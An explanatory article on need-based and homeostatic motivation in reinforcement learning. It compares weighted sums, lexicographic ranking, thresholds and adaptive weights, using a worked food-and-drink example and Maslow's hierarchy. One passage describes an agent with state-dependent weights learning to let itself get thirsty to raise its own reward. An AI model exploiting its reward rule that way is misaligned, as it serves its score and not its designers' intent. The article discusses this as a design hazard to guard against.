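# Need-based and homeostatic motivation in reinforcement learning

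## Rewards, needs and the problem of having several at once

Need-based motivation is an approach to building artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act on their surroundings and receive feedback from them. Instead of maximising a single score, the agent must keep several quantities, called needs, at adequate levels. Examples are the charge in a robot's battery and the soundness of its body. Some designs are homeostatic, meaning they imitate the way a living body holds its temperature or blood sugar close to a fixed level. They build on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward, but an agent with several needs has several rewards, so its designer must decide how to combine them. Researchers have proposed quite different ways to do this, and the choice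 strongly affects the agent's behaviour.

The question came partly from work on robots that had to stay charged and still do something useful. In 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed the press two small electromechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which steered towards light. When Elsie's batteries ran low, it headed for a lit hutch with a charger inside. Walter had wired the charger's terminals to contacts on the hutch floor, according to the Grey Walter archive at the University of the West of England. It is unclear how reliably this worked. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel shot of Elsie making straight for the hutch, though a long-exposure photograph does show the robot finding its way in. The psychologist Masanao Toda later proposed the Fungus Eater, an imaginary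 mining robot that has to survive on a distant planet, and in the 1990s Spier and McFarland studied robots that alternate between working and refuelling. The question also came from psychological theories of motivation, chiefly Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Clark Hull's theory of drives.

### Learning from one reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a reward, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines the process as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a distribution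 μ over starting states, and a discount factor γ (gamma) of at least 0 and less than 1.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of three tiles with food on the left one. The state is the tile the agent stands on, and the actions are to move one tile left, move one tile right or stay put. The reward is 0.1 for a step that ends on the food tile, -0.001 for one that ends on the middle tile and -0.018 for one that ends on the right-hand tile. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The best policy for this task is to go left until the agent reaches the food, then stay.

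"Best" here refers to the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, postponing a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about 35%. The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect from there. Staying on the food tile forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. An agent on the right-hand tile has to cross the middle first, so the value there is −0.001 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.899. This is an instance of the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over possible outcomes. Most standard learning methods rely on this equation, but it holds only because the return is a sum, which may not be true when an agent has several needs.

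An agent that starts out ignorant of T and R can still learn to act well. Q-learning, the method behind many of the need-based designs, keeps one number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

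The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the algorithm closes with each update. Suppose α is 0.2 and every estimate starts at zero. The first time the agent stays on the food tile, its estimate for staying there rises to 0.02, the second time to 0.0396, and with repetition it approaches the true value of 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally takes a random one, since otherwise it might never find the food.

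Discounting future reward can make it optimal for an agent to let itself run down. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) analysed a robot that earns reward only by working, at a site some distance from its charger, while the value of work shrinks with time. They asked how much energy the robot should take on before it starts and at what charge it should turn back. If the value of work shrinks fast enough, or the trip to the charger is long enough, the best plan is to work until the battery is flat and never return. They do not treat this as a fault because, on their account, the robot's owner cares about the work and not the robot's lifespan. Energy matters in their model only because the robot needs it to work, whereas a need-based design also makes maintaining energy a goal in itself, so the reward has more than one part.

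### Several rewards at once

Suppose the agent on the three tiles needs drink as well as food, and the right-hand tile supplies it. Matthias Rolf of Oxford Brookes University introduced a task of this kind in 2020, and Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, give these figures for their version:

| Tile | Food per step | Drink per step | Plain sum |
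|---|---|---|---|
| Food (left) | +0.1 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Middle | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Drink (right) | −0.018 | +0.02 | +0.002 |

The two middle columns make up a vector reward, which has one component for each need or objective. A Markov decision process with a vector reward is called a multi-objective Markov decision process. Its states, actions and transitions are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but its values are also vectors, written here with food first and drink second. With γ = 0.9, standing on the food tile forever is worth (1, −0.9), and standing on the drink tile forever is worth (−0.18, 0.2).

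Policies can always be compared when each is scored by a single number. Scoring them by vectors, with one number per objective, gives only what Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, call a partial ordering, in which some pairs of policies cannot be ranked. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Discarding the dominated policies removes some bad ones but far from all. For example, a policy of always eating is on the Pareto front because no other policy yields as much food, yet an animal that followed it would die of thirst.

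So the designer has to add something, and usually adds a scalarisation: any rule that turns several objective values into one number to be maximised. (Hayes and colleagues prefer the term "utility function".) Much hangs on the choice when needs conflict. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, give the example of a drone with a built-in reward for curiosity that runs out of battery while it searches for new charging stations. Exploration does serve the drone's energy supply in the long run, which is why nobody would simply leave curiosity out, but it must not come at the price of the drone's survival. The main ways of combining needs are these:

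- A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results, so that plenty of one thing can pay for a shortage of another.
- A lexicographic order is a strict ranking: in the formulation of *Lexicographic multiobjective reinforcement learning* (2022), the agent maximises the top-ranked reward and, among all the policies that do so, picks one that also maximises the next, and so on down.
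- A thresholded ranking is a lexicographic order in which a higher objective stops counting once it reaches a set level.
- Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives each internal variable a set point, the level at which the need is exactly met, sums up the distance of all the variables from their set points in one number called the drive, and rewards the agent for reducing it.
- A soft minimum is a smooth scalarisation in which the worst-met objective dominates.

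Rolf's MORE (Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials) is a soft-minimum rule that puts each objective through an exponential function, which makes shortfalls count far more than surpluses. C-MORE, another soft-minimum rule, adds a constant for each objective so the designer can give some needs priority. Smith and colleagues proposed a third, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), which is exponential for losses and logarithmic for gains, so that large gains still have some effect.

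Ranking, unlike the other methods on the list, is not strictly a scalarisation, because it compares two vectors directly and never has to produce a number. Needs with set points raise a separate problem. A higher body temperature, for example, is not always better, but Hayes and colleagues assume that more of any objective is, and treat this as part of what "objective" means. The assumption holds if the objective is closeness to the set point, so that a deviation of two degrees in either direction scores −2. Smith and colleagues describe measures of this sort.

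Q-learning needs only modest changes to handle several objectives. In the version Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2024) describe, the algorithm learns a vector of values instead of a single value, and it chooses actions by applying a scalarisation or an ordering rule to those vectors. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes the weighted sum, in which the agent multiplies each component of Q(s, a) by the weight for its objective, adds the results, and compares the totals. Al-Husaini and Rolf's agents run ordinary Q-learning separately for each objective and combine the needs only when choosing an action.

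### What the food-and-drink problem demands

The three tiles look trivial, but they leave an agent very little room. Call the running total of each reward the agent's stock of food or drink. Let the agent spend f steps on the food tile and d steps on the drink tile, and ignore the middle tile for the moment. The two stocks then change by

food: 0.1f − 0.018d

drink: 0.02d − 0.09f

Food grows only if d/f, the number of drinking steps per eating step, is below 0.1 / 0.018, or about 5.6. Drink grows only if d/f is above 0.09 / 0.02, or 4.5. Both stocks therefore grow only when the agent spends between about 82% and 85% of its time on the drink tile. At a ratio of exactly 5, each stock grows by 0.01 in six steps. An agent that stays on one tile can't make both stocks grow, so a good agent has to keep switching.

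Each round trip between the resources crosses the middle tile twice, which uses 0.002 of each resource. With one step of eating per round, the permitted range narrows to between 4.6 and 5.4 steps of drinking, so the agent must drink for exactly 5. That round takes eight steps and raises both resources by 0.008. Longer visits lose less to travel per step. An agent that eats for ten steps and drinks for fifty gains about 0.0016 of each resource per step, against 0.001 for the short round, but its stock of drink drops by 0.9 each time it eats. Whether the longer visits are better depends on how bad a temporary shortage is, which the rewards don't specify.

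A weighted sum cannot produce the switching, whatever the weights. Give food a weight of w and drink a weight of 1 − w. A step on the food tile is then worth 0.19w − 0.09, and a step on the drink tile is worth 0.02 − 0.038w. The two are equal when w is about 0.48. Above that the agent does best to settle on the food tile, and below it on the drink tile, except that very close to the balance point the cost of crossing keeps it on whichever tile it already occupies. Even at exact balance there is no reason to move, since every crossing loses a little and gains nothing. With equal weights the agent goes to the food tile and stays there. After a thousand steps it is 100 up in food and 90 down in drink, and by its own measure it is doing splendidly. (The linear agents that Smith and colleagues simulated did settle on one resource.)

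To switch at the right moments, an agent also needs some memory. If the policy assigns one fixed action to each tile, the agent always leaves the middle tile in the same direction, so it can't keep visiting both food and drink. This restriction would be harmless with one additive reward, since Roijers and colleagues cite a standard theorem that such a process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The theorem does not extend to several objectives combined by a non-linear rule. Randomness helps a bit. An agent that leaves the food tile at once, leaves the drink tile with a probability of one in five at each step, and picks a direction at random with equal odds in the middle will spend an average of five steps drinking for each step eating. But it will sometimes go to the food three times in a row, losing more than 0.27 in drink.

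The usual remedy is to augment the agent's state with a record of the rewards received so far. In Smith and colleagues' version of the problem, the record tracks food and drink separately, and past rewards fade from it by 1% per step. This record is the closest thing their agent has to bodily reserves, since the simulation includes no store of food or water that can run out and agents never die.

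Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use an even smaller example to measure how much such a record helps. The agent randomly receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) on its first step, then chooses between the same two rewards on its second. Its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent with a record of the first reward always picks the other one, ends with (4, 4) and scores 4. Without the record, it repeats the first reward half the time and scores 0 in those runs, so it averages 2.

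The score also depends on whether the scoring rule is applied before or after averaging over runs. Suppose the agent without a record tosses a coin for its second reward. Its average totals over many runs are (4, 4). The smaller of these is 4, a perfect score, even though the agent ends half its runs with nothing of one resource. Vamplew and Foale call this score, which applies the rule to the averages, the scalarised expected return. The expected scalarised return applies the rule to each run and then averages the results, which gives 2. The lower figure is normally the better measure for an agent with needs, since food left over from one run can't be used in another.

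Applying the rule even earlier, at every step, fails in a different way. The smaller component of each reward in the table is −0.09 on the food tile, −0.018 on the drink tile and −0.001 in the middle. One step of eating and five of drinking add up to −0.18, although they leave the agent with more of both resources. Six steps in the middle add up to only −0.006. An agent trained on these numbers would get the most reward by standing on the middle tile for ever while both its stocks slowly ran down.

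## The case for one weighted sum of rewards

Most designers still combine objectives with a weighted sum, even though it keeps the agent on the three tiles beside one resource forever. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear rules as "by far the most popular" for decision problems with several rewards. Designers use them mainly because almost everything researchers know about learning from one reward also applies to them.

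### What a weighted sum keeps simple

With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the agent in state s picks the action a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Because the return is a sum of rewards, policies rank the same whether the designer weights the rewards at each step, the totals of each run, or the averages over many runs. The designer can therefore combine the rewards at each step and give the agent a single number. If policies were instead scored by the smaller of two totals, their ranking could depend on when the minimum was taken.

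Combining the rewards into one weighted sum leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, so the agent needs no record of past rewards. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) restates the guarantee that Q-learning reaches the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) notes that algorithms with provable guarantees solve the weighted-sum problem in time polynomial in the size of the process.

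Many researchers use weighted sums without describing them as such. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of Hopper, a standard test with a simulated hopping robot. Its reward is 1.5v + 0.001c + h, where v is forward speed, c is the control cost term and h is a bonus for not falling over. One could fairly call staying upright a need, and the formula adds the bonus for it to the task reward.

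Designers usually add curiosity in the same way, as a bonus for novelty:

reward = task reward + β × novelty

The fixed number β sets how much the novelty is worth. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that bonuses of this kind have sped up learning in settings such as mazes. The drawback is that enough novelty will outweigh an empty battery, an objection that al-Husaini and Rolf (2022) raise against linear rules in general in *Intrinsic motivation with multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

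The weights are also easy to read, since the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If drink has twice the weight of food, the agent will give up anything less than two units of food for one of drink. Predicting what the agent will do from the weights is much harder, and *On Generalization Across Environments* describes the search for a good reward formula as trial and error.

### Is one reward enough?

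*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of a single reward. Its example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location so that they don't steal them. Maximising satiation therefore requires memory and social skill, without a separate goal for either.

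Silver and colleagues state that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, which is true by construction. They also suggest that a simple goal such as battery life or survival could force an agent in a rich environment to pursue many subgoals. A designer would then not have to weigh food against drink, because an agent rewarded for staying alive would learn to balance them. This second claim is a conjecture, and they offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn.

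Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent with one reward must be maximising either a single objective or a fixed combination of several, and that both are too restrictive. A linear combination rules out some good compromises, and some preferences, such as a lexicographic order, cannot be represented as one number. A fixed combination is also hard to revise. They imagine a self-driving car trained on a reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the car has to learn again under a new reward. An agent that kept the four objectives separate could have learned policies for many fuel prices in advance and would only need to switch to a different one.

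The car example is Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument, because it identifies information that the agent later needs and the sum destroys. Their argument from time scales is weaker. They point out that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that the two could not share one reward signal. But an ordinary return already compares a large penalty now with a smaller one later. It does lack a separate discount factor for each need, but that is a narrower objection.

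The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, while Vamplew and colleagues note that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors cover both. The point about vectors is correct, but a single reward might still suffice, because an agent might construct internal rewards of its own. Vamplew and colleagues answer that it is more practical for designers to build in the separate objectives from the start, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

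Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticize the single reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they concede more to its defenders than Vamplew and colleagues had. They accept that having many drives does not rule out a single reward. A fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and if the weights vary with context, the designer can include the context in the state. Their remaining objection is that a bodily variable with lethal limits sets a minimum to satisfy, and according to some theorems, no single reward can express such a requirement.

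### What fixed weights do with food and drink

The food-and-drink problem shows how much it matters whether the weights are allowed to vary. If the weight on food is 1 and the weight on drink is w, a step on the food tile is worth 0.1 − 0.09w and a step on the drink tile is worth 0.02w − 0.018. The last column gives the average over the eight-step round with one step of eating and five of drinking, which makes both stocks grow.

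| Weight on drink | Food tile | Middle tile | Drink tile | Eight-step round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0100 | −0.0020 | +0.0020 | +0.0020 |
| 1.05 | +0.0055 | −0.0021 | +0.0030 | +0.0021 |
| 1.073 | +0.0034 | −0.0021 | +0.0035 | +0.0021 |
| 1.10 | +0.0010 | −0.0021 | +0.0040 | +0.0021 |

With equal weights, eating for ever scores five times as much per step as the round that keeps both stocks growing. The preferred tile flips when w passes 0.118/0.11, or about 1.073. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent stays on whichever tile it is on when w is between about 1.067 and 1.078, because crossing would lose more reward than it gained. Below that range the agent eats for ever, and above it the agent drinks for ever, which leaves it about 18 down in food and 20 up in drink after a thousand steps. Raising w by roughly 1% is enough to switch the agent from eating for ever to drinking for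 ever, and no setting produces anything in between.

More careful tuning can't help. The score of any round is the average of its steps' scores, and an average can't exceed the highest score in it. The agent therefore lowers its score by leaving whichever tile is worth more.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a task with no penalty for travel. The agent moves between a hub and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible in the hub, where it can't stay for two steps running. Time in the hub has a weight of 1. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent returns to the hub every other step, which is as often as it can. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays there permanently. If both weights are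 1, every policy gets the same score, so the reward doesn't favor the right policy over the wrong ones.

### The hollow in the Pareto front

These are cases of a general limitation. Van Moffaert and colleagues note that a linear rule finds only policies in convex regions of the Pareto front. If each policy is plotted as a point, with food gained per step on one axis and drink on the other, policies with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Raising the score moves this line outwards, and the best policy is the last point it touches. That point is always a corner that sticks out, never one in a hollow between two corners.

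Always eating gives the corner at (0.1, −0.09), and always drinking gives the corner at (−0.018, 0.02). The straight line between them passes through about (0.0017, 0.0017). The eight-step round lies inside that line, at (0.001, 0.001). Longer visits bring the agent closer to the line, but no policy that keeps switching reaches it, because each crossing loses some reward.

Van Moffaert and colleagues measured the effect in Deep Sea Treasure, a test in which a submarine chooses among ten treasures that are worth more the further away they lie. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, which is concave throughout. The researchers ran the linear rule with weights across the full range and measured the area that its policies covered on such a plot. This area averaged 762, compared with 938 for a non-linear rule that minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal outcome.

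Random policies are an exception. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that if they are allowed, weighted sums can find every weakly Pareto optimal policy, meaning every policy that no other beats on all objectives at once. Random choices can produce average returns that lie between those of deterministic policies. On the three tiles, an agent that starts in the middle could go left with a probability of one in six, otherwise go right, and then stay put. Its average gain over many runs is about 0.0017 per step in both food and drink, and at the balancing weight no policy scores higher. But in every run it goes without either food or drink, so the exception is of little use to an agent that needs both.

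### Letting the weights change

A defender can best answer that the weights need not be fixed. The squirrel's reward already works this way, because if the reward is satiation, a nut is worth a lot to a hungry squirrel and nothing to a full one.

The same idea solves the three tiles. Let the weight on drink be 1.073 plus a tenth of the amount by which the stock of food exceeds the stock of drink. Each step of eating raises the weight by 0.019, and each step of drinking lowers it by 0.0038. Suppose that at every step the agent does what would be best if the current weights never changed. It eats once, which raises the weight above the band, so it crosses to the drink. It drinks until the weight falls below the band, then returns to the food. After the first trip, it settles into the round of one step eating and five steps drinking.

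Calvo-Fullana and colleagues turned this into a general method. The agent first learns a good policy for every setting of the weights. Once it is running, it adjusts each weight after every period:

new weight = old weight − η × (average reward in the period − required level)

The result can't go below zero, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A requirement the agent neglects gains weight until it determines what the agent does. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. In one test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in all 100 runs.

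A designer who makes the weights depend on the state has to guard against the agent learning to exploit them. Under the weight rule for the three tiles, an agent that plans far ahead and knows how the weight changes can do better by its own measure if it first lets itself get thirsty. Once food is 10 units ahead of drink, the weight on drink is about 2.07, and the same eight-step round earns about 0.0031 per step instead of 0.0021. Over a long enough run, this gain exceeds the reward lost while getting thirsty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent learns each policy with the weights fixed, so it never learns that it can change them.

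Earlier work on changing weights assumed that the changes came from outside. Natarajan and Tadepalli introduced the problem in 2005. Their method stored each policy the agent learned and, when the weights changed, resumed from the stored policy that scored best under the new ones. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to neural networks by giving the network the weights as an extra input. They tested it on Minecart, in which a cart digs up two ores, sells them and burns fuel, and the weights act as prices. When the weights drifted continually, their network's return fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.069 over the last 250,000 steps. A network trained only on the current weights fell short by 0.258, because it settled on one policy and used it at all prices. Abels and colleagues drew the weights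 at random, so their agent learned to follow changing priorities that it had no part in setting.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained one network to act well under any weights on energy, safety and achievement, then froze it. A second network chose the weights at each step from the current state, and its only reward was 1 for every step the agent survived. The agent learned to switch priorities without a programmed rule such as "when energy is low, look for energy", and it survived better than agents with the fixed or hand-written weightings they tried. This gives some support to the conjecture that a reward for survival can produce a balance between needs, though only in small worlds that Liu and colleagues built themselves and with the list of needs supplied in advance. The second network can also only choose among behaviours the first one has learned. They prove a bound on the resulting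 loss in performance, and the bound falls to zero if those behaviours include the best policy.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar design to a four-legged robot. While the robot carries a loose stack of objects, a second network adjusts the weights on its objectives. This network updates the weights less often than the robot moves, and its training penalises abrupt changes, since rapid swings between priorities would make the robot unstable. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to teams and generates new weights for each agent at every step, based on that agent's situation.

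Letting the weights vary loses some of the simplicity that made the weighted sum attractive. The designer can no longer read the agent's priorities from a short list of numbers, and if the weights depend on past rewards, the agent has to keep track of those rewards. Vamplew and Foale point out that such an agent must keep receiving rewards after deployment, whereas an ordinary agent can do without them once it has learned its policy. This requirement is easy to meet for a need like battery charge, because the robot carries a gauge anyway, but much harder for an objective that only a human can score.

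## Needs in order of priority: Maslow's hierarchy and agents that rank

When an agent weighs its needs against each other, enough novelty can outweigh an empty battery. A designer can prevent this by ranking the needs, so that curiosity affects the agent's choices only when the need to recharge does not. Many designers who rank needs cite the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs is the best-known ordering of human motives, though his ordering was much less strict than most of theirs.

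### Maslow's five levels

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) sorted basic human needs into five sets. The most urgent are the physiological needs, such as hunger and thirst. Next come safety, then love (including friendship and a place in a group), then esteem, and finally self-actualisation, the desire to make full use of one's abilities.

Maslow claimed that when several needs are unmet at once, the lowest dominates. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than anything else, and will use memory, perception and skill to get it. He also claimed that once a need is fairly well met, it stops motivating the person and the next one up takes over. If the lower need later goes unmet, it motivates the person again.

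Maslow warned against reading the hierarchy literally, as a program that finds the lowest need below its threshold, works on it until it is full, and then checks again. For illustration, he guessed that an average citizen might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in esteem and 10% in self-actualisation at the same time. New needs also emerge gradually. In his example, need B may not show at all when need A is 10% satisfied, but may emerge by 5% when A reaches 25%, and by 90% when A reaches 75%. In reinforcement learning terms, this looks more like a weighted sum than a ranking, with the weight on B rising as A is satisfied.

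Maslow also listed exceptions. Some people put esteem before love, and some creative people create whether or not their other needs are met. People who have never gone hungry may undervalue food. A man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect may, after starving for six months or so, be willing to sacrifice his self-respect to get the job back. Maslow was describing what people want, and did not claim that they always act on it. In an artificial agent, wanting and acting are not separate, because the ranking selects the action directly.

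The theory leaves open two questions that matter a lot for machines. The first is where curiosity belongs, which Maslow was unsure about. He tentatively proposed a basic desire to know, and noted that people often pursue it at great risk to their safety. This is little help to a designer who wants to keep a drone from exploring until its battery dies. The second is how to rank needs within a level. Hunger and thirst both belong to the lowest level, so the hierarchy does not rank food against drink.

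Maslow drew mainly on clinical experience and presented the theory as a programme for research. A page on Maslow from Illinois State University describes the empirical support as very limited, even after more than 70 years. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the early studies in *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976). Ten factor-analytic studies and three ranking studies gave the hierarchy only partial support. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they come closest to testing whether meeting one need activates the next, and they did not support that claim.

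A much larger survey, reported by Louis Tay and Ed Diener in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), covered 60,865 people in 123 countries. People tended to have their basic and safety needs met before the others. But the link between meeting a given need and well-being was largely independent of whether the other needs were met, so friendship was associated with a better life even for people who were short of food. These are correlations, and well-being is not the same as motivation, but the finding fits badly with the idea that higher needs hardly matter until the lower ones are met. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, kept the idea of priority but revised the levels on evolutionary grounds, replacing self-actualisation at the top with finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children. It also drew the levels as overlapping,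 to show that later motives add to earlier ones rather than replace them.

A machine doesn't have to resemble a person, so a ranking could still be a good design even if it is poor psychology.

### Priorities fixed in the wiring

Roboticists were building layered priorities into machines before reinforcement learning was common in robots. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT introduced the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's controller from layers of simple behaviours. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) explains that each layer connects sensors to motors on its own, and that all the layers run at once without a shared memory or clock. A robot might have one layer that turns it away from obstacles, another that makes it wander and a third that sends it towards distant places. The designer gets the bottom layer working first, then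 adds the others without changing the bottom one.

When two layers send conflicting signals, fixed connections let one layer suppress or inhibit the other. The robot never calculates how much a collision matters compared with exploring. Unlike Maslow's hierarchy, this arrangement does not guarantee priority to the most basic task. The bottom layer handles that task, but a higher layer can take control by suppressing its signals.

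This arrangement makes robots fast because they react without first building a model of the world. But the designer has to foresee the conflicts. Yang notes that most behaviour-based robots use a built-in order of priority, and that it is hard to produce complex behaviour this way. A learning agent could keep the order fixed but learn how to meet each need.

### Learning under a ranking

The standard method comes from Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They give Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of a task that calls for a ranking, because some of the laws are categorically more important than others. Their learner keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. To choose an action, it goes through the objectives in order:

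1. It finds the highest value of Q₁ in the current state and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance τ (tau).
2. Among the remaining actions, it does the same with Q₂, and so on down the ranking.
3. It picks at random from whatever is left.

Each objective uses the ordinary Q-learning update, except that the algorithm looks for the best next action only among those not ruled out by the higher-ranked objectives. Otherwise the estimate for drink could rely on a future action that the agent will never take because it gives up too much food.

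Skalse and colleagues proved that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. Most are routine: there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps trying everything. The difficult condition is that τ must be above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. For a larger τ, they proved only that the agent's return on each of the top two objectives falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ / (1 − γ).

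They also adapted the idea to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. The learner improves the top objective quickly and the next one more slowly, under the constraint that the top one stays close to the level it has reached. Each constraint has a multiplier that grows while the policy violates that constraint. In their tests, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

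### Ranking food above drink

Strict ranking fails on the three tiles whichever need comes first. If food comes first and γ = 0.9, staying on the food tile is worth 1 in food, while stepping to the middle and coming straight back is worth 0.899. The agent therefore stays without ever consulting the values for drink, and it eats for ever, as it did with equal weights. If drink comes first, the agent stays on the drink tile and drinks for ever.

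A tolerance might seem to help, since it lets the agent give up a little food for the sake of drink. Suppose the designer allows a tolerance on food only, and the agent starts on the food tile. These are the policies to which the method then leads:

| Tolerance on food | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.101 | Eats for ever |
| From 0.101 to just under 0.209 | Steps to the middle tile and stays there |
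| 0.209 or more | Drinks for ever |

The middle row is the strangest, because the agent gets neither food nor drink. At a tolerance of 0.101, the agent may leave the food tile, since the loss from 1 to 0.899 is within the limit. But that figure assumes that the agent goes back to eating on the next step. When that step comes, the same tolerance applies again, and the agent stays in the middle because standing still loses less drink than going back to eat. Going on to the drink tile would sacrifice too much food to pass the first filter. The small losses allowed at each step add up, and the return in food, which the ranking was supposed to protect, drops from 1 to −0.01. This loss of 1.01 is exactly the maximum of τ / (1 − γ) that Skalse and colleagues allow for.

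Thresholded ranking does better if the agent has a record of its stocks. Suppose the agent heads for the food tile whenever its stock of food is below 1, and for the drink tile otherwise. Starting on the food tile with both stocks at zero, it eats for ten steps and leaves. Its food drops just below 1 during the crossing, so it turns back, eats once more and leaves again. It then alternates between one step of eating and five or six of drinking. Its food stays close to 1 and its drink rises by about 0.002 per step.

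So a threshold produces the switching that neither strict ranking nor fixed weights could. But the agent's drink level has fallen by 0.99 by the time it first leaves the food without turning back, and it takes roughly 450 steps to make up the shortage. With a threshold of 10, the shortage is just over 9 and the recovery takes about 4,600 steps. If a shortage of 0.5 were fatal, any threshold of 0.5 or more would kill the agent before its first drink. A threshold of zero avoids this but leaves the agent with no reserve of food. The right threshold depends on how much thirst the agent can survive, and it can't be determined from the rewards.

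The designer could instead set the threshold on average intake per step, but then both stocks can grow only if the threshold is between zero and about 0.0035, a small fraction of the 0.1 of food per step that constant eating yields. Above that range, the agent has to eat so often that its water slowly runs out.

### Following several gradients in order

Thresholds cause similar trouble in larger problems. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) point out that earlier methods for continuous actions need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their method instead works with the directions in which the policy can change.

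For each objective, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves that objective fastest. It then looks for a direction that comes as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective without making any higher-ranked one worse. Take a policy with only two parameters. Suppose safety improves fastest in the direction g₁ = (1, 0) and the task reward in the direction g₂ = (−1, 1). Following g₂ would reduce safety, so the algorithm removes the part that conflicts:

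d = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

A small enough step in this direction improves the task reward and leaves safety unchanged. With more than two objectives, removing one conflict can bring back another. Qiu and colleagues therefore use Dykstra's algorithm, a method from the 1980s that cycles through the conflicts, keeping track of what it has removed, until it reaches the closest permitted direction. With one goal, each search took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With 100 goals, Dykstra's algorithm was no longer faster.

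An update that leaves safety unchanged is not enough if the policy is still unsafe. In the example, d does nothing for safety, so an agent that always followed it would never become safer. The algorithm therefore draws a random number N before each update and ignores every objective ranked below N. With two objectives, about half the updates work on safety alone. If the objectives conflict so badly that no useful direction exists, the algorithm drops the lowest-ranked one and tries again.

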